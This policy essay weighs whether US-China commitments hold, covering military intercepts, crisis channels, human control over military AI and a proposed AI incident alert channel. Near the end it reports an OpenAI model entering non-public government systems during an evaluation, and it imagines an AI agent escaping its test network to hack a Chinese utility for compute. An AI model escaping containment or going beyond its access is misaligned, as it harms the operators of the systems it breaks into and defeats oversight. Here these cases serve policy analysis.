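In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021. That was more than in the previous decade. The total was nearly 300 with intercepts of allied and partner aircraft included. In one case, in December 2022, a Chinese fighter flew within about 6 metres of an American surveillance plane.

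The Pentagon's own category, "coercive and risky", is wider than "unsafe", so not every case was a near miss. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a Beijing think tank, counted about a thousand flights a year by large American surveillance planes over the South China Sea in 2022 and 2023. If most of the 180 incidents had involved such flights, roughly one flight in eleven would have met a risky intercept. The true rate was probably lower, because the Pentagon counted incidents across the whole region and included other types of aircraft.

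Crews on both sides see an encounter as it happens and can film it, but a video doesn't settle who caused the danger or whether the distance was safe. Days after the Pentagon released its footage, China's defence ministry published its own video of an American destroyer, the USS *Ralph Johnson*, which it accused of turning sharply and cutting across the path of a Chinese warship that August. Each government could observe the other's conduct and still deny that its own crews had broken the rules.

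Xi and Joe Biden agreed to restore military contacts when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. American officials then reported that risky intercepts of their aircraft had fallen markedly. The most likely explanation for the earlier rise and this fall is that Chinese commanders first encouraged or tolerated aggressive flying and then restrained it. The Pentagon had already described the intercepts as a centralised campaign to make the United States change its operations. The encounter rules can't explain either change, because their wording stayed the same throughout. Poor training can't either, because Chinese pilots could hardly have learned better habits in the weeks around a summit.

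Beijing can control its own fighter pilots, whereas with the fentanyl and missile-parts promises it could blame companies it struggled to police. It did not show every country the restraint it showed American aircraft. In May 2024 a Chinese fighter released flares in front of an Australian naval helicopter over the Yellow Sea, and in February 2025 another released flares near an Australian patrol plane. China's restraint towards American aircraft was probably part of an effort to calm relations with Washington, so it could end if those relations worsen.

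### Whether to answer the phone

American officials want the channels open at all times, especially in a crisis. Austin told a security conference in Singapore in June 2023 that dialogue "is not a reward". If two aircraft collide, commanders on each side may assume the worst about the other's intentions and act before they learn what happened, so on this view China's refusals endanger both countries.

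Many Chinese officials and scholars, by contrast, say the danger comes from American forces operating close to China, and that a guaranteed line would encourage more of these patrols by making them safer for Washington. Some compare such a line to a seat belt for a driver who speeds. At the same conference, Li Shangfu asked why all these incidents happened near China and not near other countries. If the patrols are the problem, leaving a call unanswered puts pressure on Washington, because American commanders are less sure that they could contain an accident.

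The argument is coherent, but it depends on how far patrols fall. The risk of a military clash is roughly the number of patrols, times the chance that a patrol leads to an accident, times the chance that an accident escalates. Suppose a reliable line halves the chance of escalation. If accidents on each patrol stay equally likely, withholding the line lowers the risk only if it persuades the United States to cut its patrols by more than half. The think tank's figures show no such cut, with about as many American surveillance flights in 2023, when China was refusing most military talks, as in 2022. Withholding communication therefore looks like a poor way to reduce patrols, though China may also have hoped to discourage visits and arms sales to Taiwan.

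Some of the silence may have a simpler cause. Chinese officers have little freedom to speak before the Communist Party's leaders settle on a position, and the leaders may not have one in the first hours of a crisis. An officer who says the wrong thing takes a greater personal risk than one who doesn't answer the call. If so, China might fail to answer even when it isn't trying to apply pressure.

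Chinese opinion also varies. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) cites a Chinese military expert who says regular dialogue can reduce miscalculation and good emergency communication can keep an unexpected incident from escalating. This is close to the American argument. But the expert was praising talks that were already going well, which is easier than defending them during a dispute over Taiwan.

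China has continued to use military talks as leverage since they resumed. In November 2024 its defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a gathering in Laos, with China blaming American conduct over Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first breakdown in a year.

The maritime talks have been more reliable lately. Officers met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, and China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they reviewed how the two sides had carried out the encounter rules over the year. The United States had tightened its chip controls two days before the meeting began, but China did not cancel. This is encouraging evidence that the talks can continue through trade disputes. Most of China's past suspensions followed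 disputes over Taiwan, however, so it is little evidence that the talks would continue through the next Taiwan crisis.

### The 2026 memorandum on crisis communications

The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) cited people familiar with the talks as saying that the two sides had been discussing better military channels before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. After the visit, the two sides announced that they had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News noted that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Neither government has published a draft, so outsiders do not know which officers would talk, what would count as a crisis or how quickly a call must be answered.

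There is no public sign that the two sides had signed it by early December. Their working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in Washington on 2–3 November. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesman describes the meeting as an exchange of views on carrying out what the presidents had agreed, and does not mention a signing. On 15 November, Profile.ru's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the negotiators hoped to agree before the Shenzhen summit but were moving slowly because of disagreements within the American administration. If that is right, Washington is at least partly responsible for the delay this time.

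Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Crisis lines are most useful when leaders do not get along, but Trump's remarks in Shenzhen tied stability to the two leaders themselves. He told Xi that as long as they were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", according to Ng.

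The clearest difference from the earlier memoranda so far is that in 2026 the leaders announced an intention to sign, whereas in 2014 they announced texts that their defence ministries had already concluded, and the Pentagon published them. The 2015 annex already covered use of the telephone link in a crisis, so the subject is less new than it sounds. The word "prevention" may mean that the new text also covers conduct before an incident, but the 2014 encounter rules already do some of that.

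To improve on the annex, the memorandum would have to make it harder for either side to leave a call unanswered. It could require each side to keep a duty officer on the line at all hours, with standing permission to answer and pass on basic facts, such as where a plane came down and whether the crew is alive. Regular test calls would show whether anyone picks up. The memorandum could also require someone senior to reply within a few hours. But it is hard to think of a penalty for an unanswered call that would work as well as the one that enforces the deadlines for end-use checks. Cutting off other military talks in response would only reduce communication further.

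## What separated the commitments that held from those that did not

The military channels could keep failing because the wording is loose, because a side faces no penalty for leaving a call unanswered, or because relations between the two countries are often bad. This case alone can't show which of these matters. Comparing cases helps a little. The truce on rare earths, for example, has lasted even though its terms are loose too.

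The table covers promises since 1992. A promise counts as held if conduct mostly matched its wording while it was in force. A promise made by both governments counts only if both kept it.

| Promise | Who had to act | How a breach would show | Penalty | How long it held and how it ended | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit missile exports (China, 1992–2000) | Arms makers and many parts suppliers | American intelligence, sometimes years later | Sanctions, often lifted for a new promise | Reported breaches within a year; sales of complete missiles stopped, but parts continued | No |
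| No help for uninspected nuclear sites (China, 1996) | A few state corporations and some suppliers | American intelligence | Sanctions, or no American reactors | Help shrank over several years, with some later cases | Mostly |
| No new nuclear work with Iran (China, 1997) | A few state corporations | American intelligence, later the IAEA | No American reactors | State projects ended; some companies sold parts | Mostly |
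| No nuclear missiles aimed at each other (both, 1998) | Missile crews | It would not | None | Nobody can tell | Unknown |
| Allow end-use checks (China, 2004) | One ministry | A missed visit | None until 2022, then blacklisting | Lapsed by 2022, then resumed under deadlines | No |
| No forced technology transfer (China, repeatedly since 2010) | Officials at every level | Complaints from companies afraid to complain | None until the 2018 tariffs | Probably never held | No |
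| Safe military encounters and regular talks (both, 1998 and 2014) | Defence ministries and crews | Film of encounters; cancelled meetings | None | Talks cut off in 2001 and 2022; risky intercepts rose, then fell after 2023 | No |
| No commercial hacking (both, 2015) | Security agencies and many contractors | Visible break-ins with a hidden purpose | Threatened sanctions | About two years of less theft; broken by 2018 | No |
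| Ban fentanyl-type drugs (China, 2019) | National regulators | Anyone could read the law | Tariffs | In force since May 2019 | Yes |
| Buy $200 billion more American exports (China, 2020) | State buyers and private companies | Published trade figures | Undefined, never used | Missed throughout; expired after two years | No |
| Cut tariffs under the same deal (US, 2020) | The administration | Published tariff rates | Undefined, never used | Carried out within a month | Yes |
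| Police sellers of fentanyl ingredients (China, 2023) | Local police and thousands of firms | Cases China chose to publish | A tariff in 2025–26 | Arrests and closures, but uneven | No |
| Trade truce on rare earths and technology (both, 2025) | A few ministries | Shortages and new rules | Each can stop its own exports | Thirteen months so far, with complaints from both | Mostly |

### What the success rate is worth

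Leaving out the unknown case, five of the twelve promises held. It is tempting to use this as the chance that the next promise will hold. A standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every possible success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one kept promise and one broken promise to the record:

(5 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 43%

But several verdicts are debatable. Chinese contacts with Pakistan's nuclear programme continued for years after 1996, and the truce may not have held if American manufacturers are still short of magnets. If both count as broken, the estimated compliance rate falls to 29 percent. Hackers stole less for about two years, though, and inspectors got back in. If instead those two commitments count as kept, the rate rises to 57 percent. Even if every verdict in the table is right, twelve cases are so few that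 the 90 percent range for the underlying rate runs from about 22 to 65 percent.

The choice of cases matters as much. The table starts after 1982, so it omits the American promise that year to limit arms sales to Taiwan, which is hard to reconcile with the sale of 150 fighters ten years later. It also omits the rule on reactor exports that China accepted in 2004, because China made that promise to a group of suppliers and not to Washington. Counting both as broken lowers the compliance rate from 43 percent to 38 percent. If we instead count China's eight or more promises on technology transfer separately, the rate drops from 43 percent to 29 percent or lower.

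The twelve cases are also linked, so they provide less evidence than twelve separate ones would. China's purchases and the American tariff cuts came from one deal, both nuclear promises helped China obtain the same American reactors, and the 2025 truce included a cut in the fentanyl tariff. The two governments also chose which promises to make, presumably because each expected to gain. The record therefore leaves out the promises that one of them refused to make, which would probably have been harder to keep. If all a reader knows about a new AI promise is that Washington and Beijing made it, this record should leave them almost as unsure as before about whether it will be kept.

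### Which explanations survive

How precisely a commitment was worded explains little about whether it held, as the missile pledges already suggested. China agreed to purchase targets specified to a tenth of a billion dollars and missed them, while the truce has lasted without any published tonnage for rare earths. Clear wording makes a breach easier to establish, but that helps only if someone then acts on it.

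The presence of outside observers also does not explain which commitments held. China fell short on its purchases even though anyone with access to trade statistics could see it, while its help to Pakistan's nuclear programme declined at sites that inspectors could not visit. Observers are still needed to judge whether a commitment held, as the targeting pledge shows.

Whether a government can fulfil a promise in one step seems to matter more than how easily the other side can detect a violation. China banned fentanyl-type drugs by publishing a rule, and the United States cut tariffs the same way. After that, keeping the promise required only that nobody reverse it. Controlling chemical sales, by contrast, requires local police to find new sellers every month. The other side is much more likely to detect a continuing flow than a single act, yet most of the promises that failed concerned continuing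 flows, such as hacking, missile parts and purchases, and the failures were eventually detected.

Domestic law works well when the promise is to pass a law, but it is much less reliable when the law is only a means of controlling companies. China published missile export regulations in 2002 and has repeatedly lengthened its lists of controlled fentanyl ingredients, but sales continued in both cases.

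How little a government had to give up is a better predictor of whether it kept a commitment. The drug ban required little of China, and the United States gave up almost nothing when it renounced commercial hacking. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons probably required as little, since neither president would ever have considered letting an AI decide on a launch, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues. There are exceptions. Fighter pilots give up almost nothing by keeping a safe distance, but Chinese pilots often didn't keep one. China also largely kept its promise on Iran, even though that meant giving up business. The larger problem, which Downs and colleagues raised about treaties, is that governments keep undemanding promises because the promises require so little.

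Nearly every promise came with a reward, so rewards alone can't explain why some promises held and others didn't. Their timing might, since the US got better results by withholding reactors until China acted than by lifting missile sanctions in exchange for promises. In the truce, each side delivers its half gradually and can stop.

The general state of relations explains when the two governments talk. China cut off meetings in August 2022, for example. But the drug ban stayed in force throughout, and China let American inspectors back into its companies just a few months later, while relations were still terrible.

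This leaves two explanations: whether a penalty was ready beforehand and how many people had to act. The end-use checks are the best evidence for the first because the promise and the ministry stayed the same while the penalty changed. Visits lapsed when missing one carried no penalty, and resumed soon after Washington threatened to blacklist the companies concerned. The penalty has to be one that the punishing government will use, unlike the heavy sanctions for selling complete missiles.

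All five commitments that held depended mainly on a few central bodies, and none that depended on large numbers of companies or local officials held. A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), draws a hopeful conclusion for AI by comparing the 50,000 exporters that American trade controls had to deal with in 2019 to the perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier of AI, whose chief executives either government can summon by name. A rule on auditing large training runs would have to cover only about twenty laboratories.

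The comparison is useful for commitments about training, but less so once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model. The essay warns that open-weight models are closing the window. Having few actors also doesn't help if the government itself wants to break the promise. The end-use checks and the military promises, the two failed commitments that depended on central bodies, had no ready penalty for violations.

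The two explanations together fit all twelve cases, which should make us suspicious. A trait assigned to the cases by coin toss would match at least ten of the outcomes about 2 percent of the time. With nine candidate explanations, the chance that at least one matches that well by luck is about 16 percent. The nine also form 36 possible pairs, which gives more chances for a lucky match, and anyone who knows the outcomes can bias a verdict to improve the fit. The change in the end-use checks after 2022 is better evidence than the pattern across the table.

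### McGuire and the case for leverage first

People who disagree about AI agreements mostly know this history but draw different lessons from it. Chris McGuire, who thinks China's arms control record is poor, begins his argument with China's incentives. He argues that Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about a terrorist with a dangerous AI model, so they will use safety talks to seek access to chips.

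McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope that China behaves well. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which led Washington and Moscow to sign a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months. Or it could close the loopholes in its chip controls and, by his estimate, extend the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. He prefers the third option, arguing that a China that far behind would want limits on American AI and would be more likely to keep an agreement because it would fear detection and reprisal.

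The end-use checks support his view, since China responded to a credible threat to its technology supply, but they also suggest that the demand has to be modest. The China Focus essay takes three conditions for successful economic pressure from William Norris, a scholar at Texas A&M University. The target must need the trade more than the side applying pressure does, it must have no easy alternative supplier, and it must be able to accept what that side asks. Arranging a factory visit easily meets the third condition, but accepting permanent second place in AI probably doesn't.

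The trade truce is harder for McGuire to explain. When the United States widened its blacklist in September 2025, China responded with rare earth controls, and Washington soon suspended the expansion. Maximum pressure would invite the same response, and McGuire does not discuss rare earths in his proposal. The American lead also might not grow as he expects. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows that years of chip restrictions have not kept Chinese developers from approaching the frontier, though she accepts that they still trail.

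Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say China strongly favours arms control on AI, partly because it "intends to cheat" and gain an advantage, while McGuire thinks China is deeply sceptical of arms control. Both views are compatible with the missile exports. But if Beijing made promises only to cheat, it is hard to see why it ended its state nuclear projects in Iran.

### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports regular talks but opposes any binding limit on AI. It describes two ways a treaty can hurt the side that honours it. Members of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 spent years designing their fleets around its limits before Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without regard to them. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union remained a member while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

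The institute thinks AI carries both dangers because there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage" to count, and a research programme that complies looks the same as one that doesn't. The 2015 hacking agreement supports this concern, since investigators could see the break-ins but not the purpose that made them a breach. The naval example fits less well, because both Japan and the United States exceeded the limits while still members.

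Talks are also less dependable than the institute's advice implies. The institute cites the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington as a model, but talks between Washington and Beijing have often been the first thing to stop in a dispute. A channel with no obligations attached therefore seems a poor choice if the aim is communication that survives a crisis.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The trade truce is a good precedent, because it has lasted even though neither government trusts the other. But manufacturers notice within weeks when magnets don't arrive, while neither government has a comparably quick sign that a laboratory in the other country has broken a limit on training.

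### Parallel steps without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid the problem by having nothing to enforce. They adopt a suggestion from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that the two governments hold "parallel" discussions and take parallel actions. Each would test models or add safeguards because it thought it should, regardless of what the other did. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan adds that what each country does at home matters more than any agreement between them, at least for now.

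The record is probably safest to rely on for precautions that each government wants anyway. A government has little reason to cheat on such a precaution, and its rival loses little if the precaution lapses. Parallel steps could also help where the danger comes from ignorance. For example, an American AI lab that learned of a better way to test models for dangerous biological knowledge might adopt it without any promise from Beijing.

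But the approach excludes the method that most clearly changed China's conduct, which was withholding American reactors until China acted. MacCarthy and Schonander reject that sort of exchange for AI. They might reasonably answer that reactors were easier to trade than computing power. Even so, parallel steps can't secure a precaution that either side would take only if the other did too, and some of the most valuable limits on AI may be of that kind.

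### Crisis management first

Paul Triolo puts more weight on preventing an accident from becoming a conflict. In DigiChina's forum on the Beijing summit, he calls for crisis channels and defensive cooperation, and says Washington should at least consider including China in shared efforts to protect critical infrastructure. He thinks both countries have overused threats to each other's supply chains, which has hurt companies and allies without giving either country stable leverage.

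*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), published by Asia Society, where he is a fellow, adds a practical reason to start small. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who can test an advanced model are usually not the people who can decide policy. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no power over releases, and the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days in April 2026. The Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes, some of which test models, and it has no formal authority to negotiate. The roadmap therefore predicts one to two years of work on technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, and no single treaty.

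China declined a US call during the balloon incident of February 2023. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit, and they take the military maritime talks as a model. Those talks have survived since 1998, but China suspended them in 2022, so even a long-running dialogue can be unavailable in a given month.

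Experience with such talks seems to make people more pessimistic. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in US-China dialogues, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The scores mean little because they come from only thirteen people, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap between the groups fits the history of military talks and hotlines.

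### Chinese doubts about Washington

Americans usually ask whether China would keep an AI agreement, but several Chinese scholars ask the same about the United States. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says Washington wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls against the Chinese developers it would need to work with. In September she asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the November chip rule was issued days before the Shenzhen summit.

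Cai says American policy in Trump's second term has become more transactional and gives officials much wider discretion, which makes it harder for Beijing to know how long a concession will last. The treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026 is a good example, though not one Cai uses. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the US government restricted foreign access three days after the model's release, then lifted the restriction within about five weeks. A Chinese negotiator has reason to discount an American promise about access if even an American company can't predict the rules for its own product.

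These scholars are open to cooperation but want it to be reciprocal. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai as saying that China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance rules that Washington defines alone. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster went further, saying Washington must first prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Making this a condition for substantive talks could also be a way to avoid them, even though the demand sounds fair.

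Fudan University's researchers call chip controls the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity on AI. By that test, the November rule makes Washington look insincere, even if it broke no written promise. The 2020 trade deal counts against this side of the argument, because Washington cut its tariffs as agreed and China missed its purchase commitments. Xiao also criticizes Beijing, which by September had not published an agenda for the AI dialogue it agreed to in May.

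## Commitments on military AI and incident warnings

Most of the older promises that held depended on a few central bodies. Promises about military AI would too, since each country's armed forces answer to one leadership. But neither government has prepared a penalty for a breach, and much of what the promises cover happens inside software that the other side will never see. The alert channel also works only if a government is willing to report a failure on its own side.

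### The wording from Lima and Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Asia Society, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries in mid-2026.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI may still analyse radar data, warn of incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order. If a president launched a retaliatory strike because of a false AI warning that left six minutes to respond, both governments would still have kept the commitment.

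The Shenzhen understanding has no agreed wording to examine, and Scott Bessent described it in several ways in one interview quoted by AsiaOne. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, including a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile. The last covers only the start of a large operation, so an officer could launch a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets.

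In the Chinese account, from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it covers all AI, and "control" is arguably stronger than "involved". But Xi was describing what the two countries should do, and he did not mention weapons or military operations. The accounts overlap only on the general idea that people should stay in charge.

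Nine days before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Americans therefore probably did raise the subject, but his remark is weak evidence of what Xi accepted. Donald Trump gave a vaguer account, telling NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

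The published accounts leave several terms open, and the choice of reading decides what would count as a breach.

| Open question | Loose reading | Strict reading | A case that divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is "major"? | An invasion or a large missile strike | Any use of lethal force | One drone sinks a patrol boat |
| What is "involved"? | An officer switches the system on | A person approves each target | Drones hunt for hours after launch |
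| What is "control"? | Someone could stop the system | Someone directs it throughout | A drone loses its radio link |
| Do advice and target selection count? | Only the final order matters | A person must also weigh the options | An officer approves 100 machine-chosen targets in an hour |

The officer in the last row has 36 seconds for each target. She is certainly involved, but she may be doing little more than pressing a button. Neither government has said whether that level of involvement would be enough.

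### Human control of nuclear launch

Both governments want to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, regardless of their promise to do so. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders have always kept tight control over their nuclear weapons, and they would give up that control if they handed authority to software.

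A leader might still be tempted to automate nuclear launch if he feared that a surprise attack would kill him before he could order retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. If it lost contact with the leadership and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch the remaining missiles. The Soviets kept people in that system, but the same fear could lead a government to remove them. China has more reason to fear such an attack than the United States does because its arsenal is smaller.

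Outsiders can read official doctrine and watch some exercises, but they can't examine launch software, so compliance with this promise would have to be rated "unknown", like compliance with the 1998 pledge on missile targeting. There is also no agreed penalty for breaking it. The main deterrent is that an automatic launch system could start a nuclear war by mistake, which would destroy the country that built it too. This is a good reason to expect both governments to keep the promise, but they would have the same reason to avoid such systems if they had never made it.

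The American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could eventually allow each side to explain its safeguards. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that the leaders gave no time frame and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, picks out nuclear war, United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts as the text's main points, but not AI.

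### Human approval of major operations

Neither the US nor China wants software to start a war, so a promise to require human approval for any major operation would be fairly easy to keep in peacetime. It would be harder to keep during a war, because a commander facing hundreds of incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond, and the enemy will try to cut the communications needed to get approval.

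Outsiders would notice a major operation, but hardly any could tell who approved it. Exercises would provide some evidence, because if units regularly pause to request and receive orders, an eavesdropper can detect the exchange even without reading it. American budgets and doctrine also reveal a lot about how the Pentagon plans to use AI, while China publishes much less, so Beijing could check American compliance with this promise better than Washington could check China's.

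A breach would also put the government responsible in an awkward position. Suppose a Chinese system attacked an American ship without an order. Beijing would have to either admit that it had broken the promise or falsely say that an officer had approved the strike, which would mean claiming responsibility for an act of war. Admitting the breach is much safer for both countries, so the promise should not penalise it heavily. A workable version might require a government to report an unauthorised attack immediately, stop it and pay for the damage.

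### Limits on autonomous weapons

Both militaries want the autonomous weapons that the promise would restrict. When the enemy jams a drone's radio, the drone can keep fighting only if it can choose its own targets. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. A Pentagon directive from the same year required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve each shot.

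China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covers only weapons that nobody can switch off and that keep learning on their own in unexpected ways. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little. Chinese commentators recognise that the wider problem is growing. Xiao Junyong (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, writes that AI is moving rapidly into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making.

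Each side would gain most from cheating during a war over Taiwan, when both would be jamming heavily and neither would care much about diplomatic penalties. The obvious response to a breach, removing the limits on one's own weapons, would punish the other side only if it had been relying on those limits, and a side that had already cheated probably wasn't.

### Seeing autonomy from the outside

A drone can carry the same camera, processor and radio whether or not it needs an operator's permission to attack. If it does, it sends the operator a picture and waits; otherwise, it attacks as soon as its software calculates a high enough probability that it has found a target. The difference may be a single setting, which a technician can change before take-off and change back after landing. An outside observer could not tell which mode a drone uses from satellite photographs, parades, factory visits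 or purchase contracts.

Hardware can sometimes prove autonomy but can almost never rule it out. If a drone that hunts moving targets has no radio link, nobody can be approving its shots. If it has a link, the operator may or may not be using it. Drones that keep finding moving vehicles under heavy jamming are probably choosing their own targets, but drones that hit fixed buildings may just be following coordinates, as cruise missiles have for decades.

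Wreckage is better evidence, since engineers can sometimes recover software from a surviving memory chip. But the owner can encrypt the software or design it to erase itself. Even a complete copy may show what the drone could do but not which mode it was in. Investigators would also get most wreckage after fighting had started, when the limit had already failed.

As with missile targeting, watching for years would not help much, and no plausible penalty will deter a breach that nobody can detect.

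Researchers have concentrated instead on AI development, where inspectors could count large numbers of expensive chips in a few buildings. The 2026 survey *How to Catch a GPU* deals with AI development, as does Scher and Thiergart's earlier survey. A drone needs only a small processor, often of a kind also used in phones or cars, so counting processors would reveal little about how an army uses its drones.

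Other proposals from 2026 would improve understanding but would not let anyone observe compliance. Some Chinese scholars want the two countries to agree on terminology and work through hypothetical AI accidents, together or in parallel. Such an exercise could force officers to say whether switching a system on counts as human involvement. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

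An older idea from arms control research comes closer to real observation. Each time an operator approved an attack, the control station would save a record and compute a short code from it, called a hash. Changing even one letter of the record would produce a different hash. The military would give the other side the hash at once but keep the record secret. If the two sides later disagreed about an attack, the military could reveal the record, and the other side could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

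This would make it hard to invent an approval afterwards, but it would not prove that a person rather than a program pressed the button, or that the military had recorded every attack. An enemy could also infer how busy a unit was from the number of hashes alone. The method might suit an investigation after a peacetime accident, but neither military would accept it in wartime.

### How the alert channel came about

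Bessent proposed the alert channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), each government would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented it as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. Jamieson Greer said the talks did not include chip export controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, so China was offered only US warnings in return for its own.

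At first China's state news agency listed AI among the subjects of the talks but did not mention the American proposal. Within a week both governments had announced the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The American text promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term. The Chinese text says "AI incidents".

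That one sentence is a firmer commitment than anything from Shenzhen, because both governments published it. But it commits them only to setting up a channel, so either could comply without ever sending a warning.

The threshold for sending a warning is one of the main gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a case that would test it. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would surely have wanted to know, but Washington might have decided that such a small intrusion didn't threaten national security. If the threshold is very low, however, officers who receive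 trivial alerts every day will stop reading them carefully.

EconoTimes reports that Bessent spoke of each government giving notice of incidents involving "its" models. That wording works for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but works badly for an open-weight model, which a criminal in a third country could download and modify. Either government could reasonably say that such a model was no longer its own in any useful sense.

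Neither government has said who will staff the channel. Trade negotiators now handle most of the AI talks, and Fudan University points out that they meet often and have a fairly stable relationship. But they are not on duty around the clock, and few of them could judge a technical report. In 2024, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side of the Geneva talks, while several Chinese technology and planning agencies supported the Foreign Ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Any of these bodies could staff the channel, but which one does matters less than whether someone is always on duty and authorized to act.

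The public texts also don't require a reply to an alert or specify what should happen after one. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for cooperation on crisis management despite the mistrust. A fixed procedure would help because a duty officer could follow it without trusting the other country.

### If an AI agent escaped

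Suppose an American company is training an AI agent, a model that can act on computers by itself, to find flaws in software. The agent escapes from its test network and breaks into a Chinese electric utility's network to get more computing power. The times below are invented, but the order of events is realistic.

| Hour | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent leaves the test network | Nobody has noticed |
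| 2 | Nobody has noticed | Engineers find the break-in and trace it to American servers |
| 4 | The company notices and begins to shut the agent down | State security officials take over the case |
| 7 | The company tells the government | Leaders meet to decide whether this is an attack |
| 10 | Officials decide that the incident qualifies and send an alert | Leaders may already have ordered a response |

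A skilled intrusion from American servers into a power company would look to Beijing like the work of American intelligence. Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing security research centre, warns that rivals could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. In this example, the alert arrives three hours after China's leaders have met. If the American company had to report within an hour of noticing the intrusion, and a duty officer could forward the report at once, the alert would arrive at hour 5, two hours before the meeting. Most of the time saved would come from US domestic rules, which Washington could adopt without China's agreement.

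In the alert, Washington would have to make the painful admission that an American company had lost control of its model, at a time when the administration was resisting new AI regulation. For the alert to be useful, Washington would also have to disclose which systems the agent had entered and which flaws it had used. American intelligence agencies might have wanted to keep some of those flaws secret for their own use.

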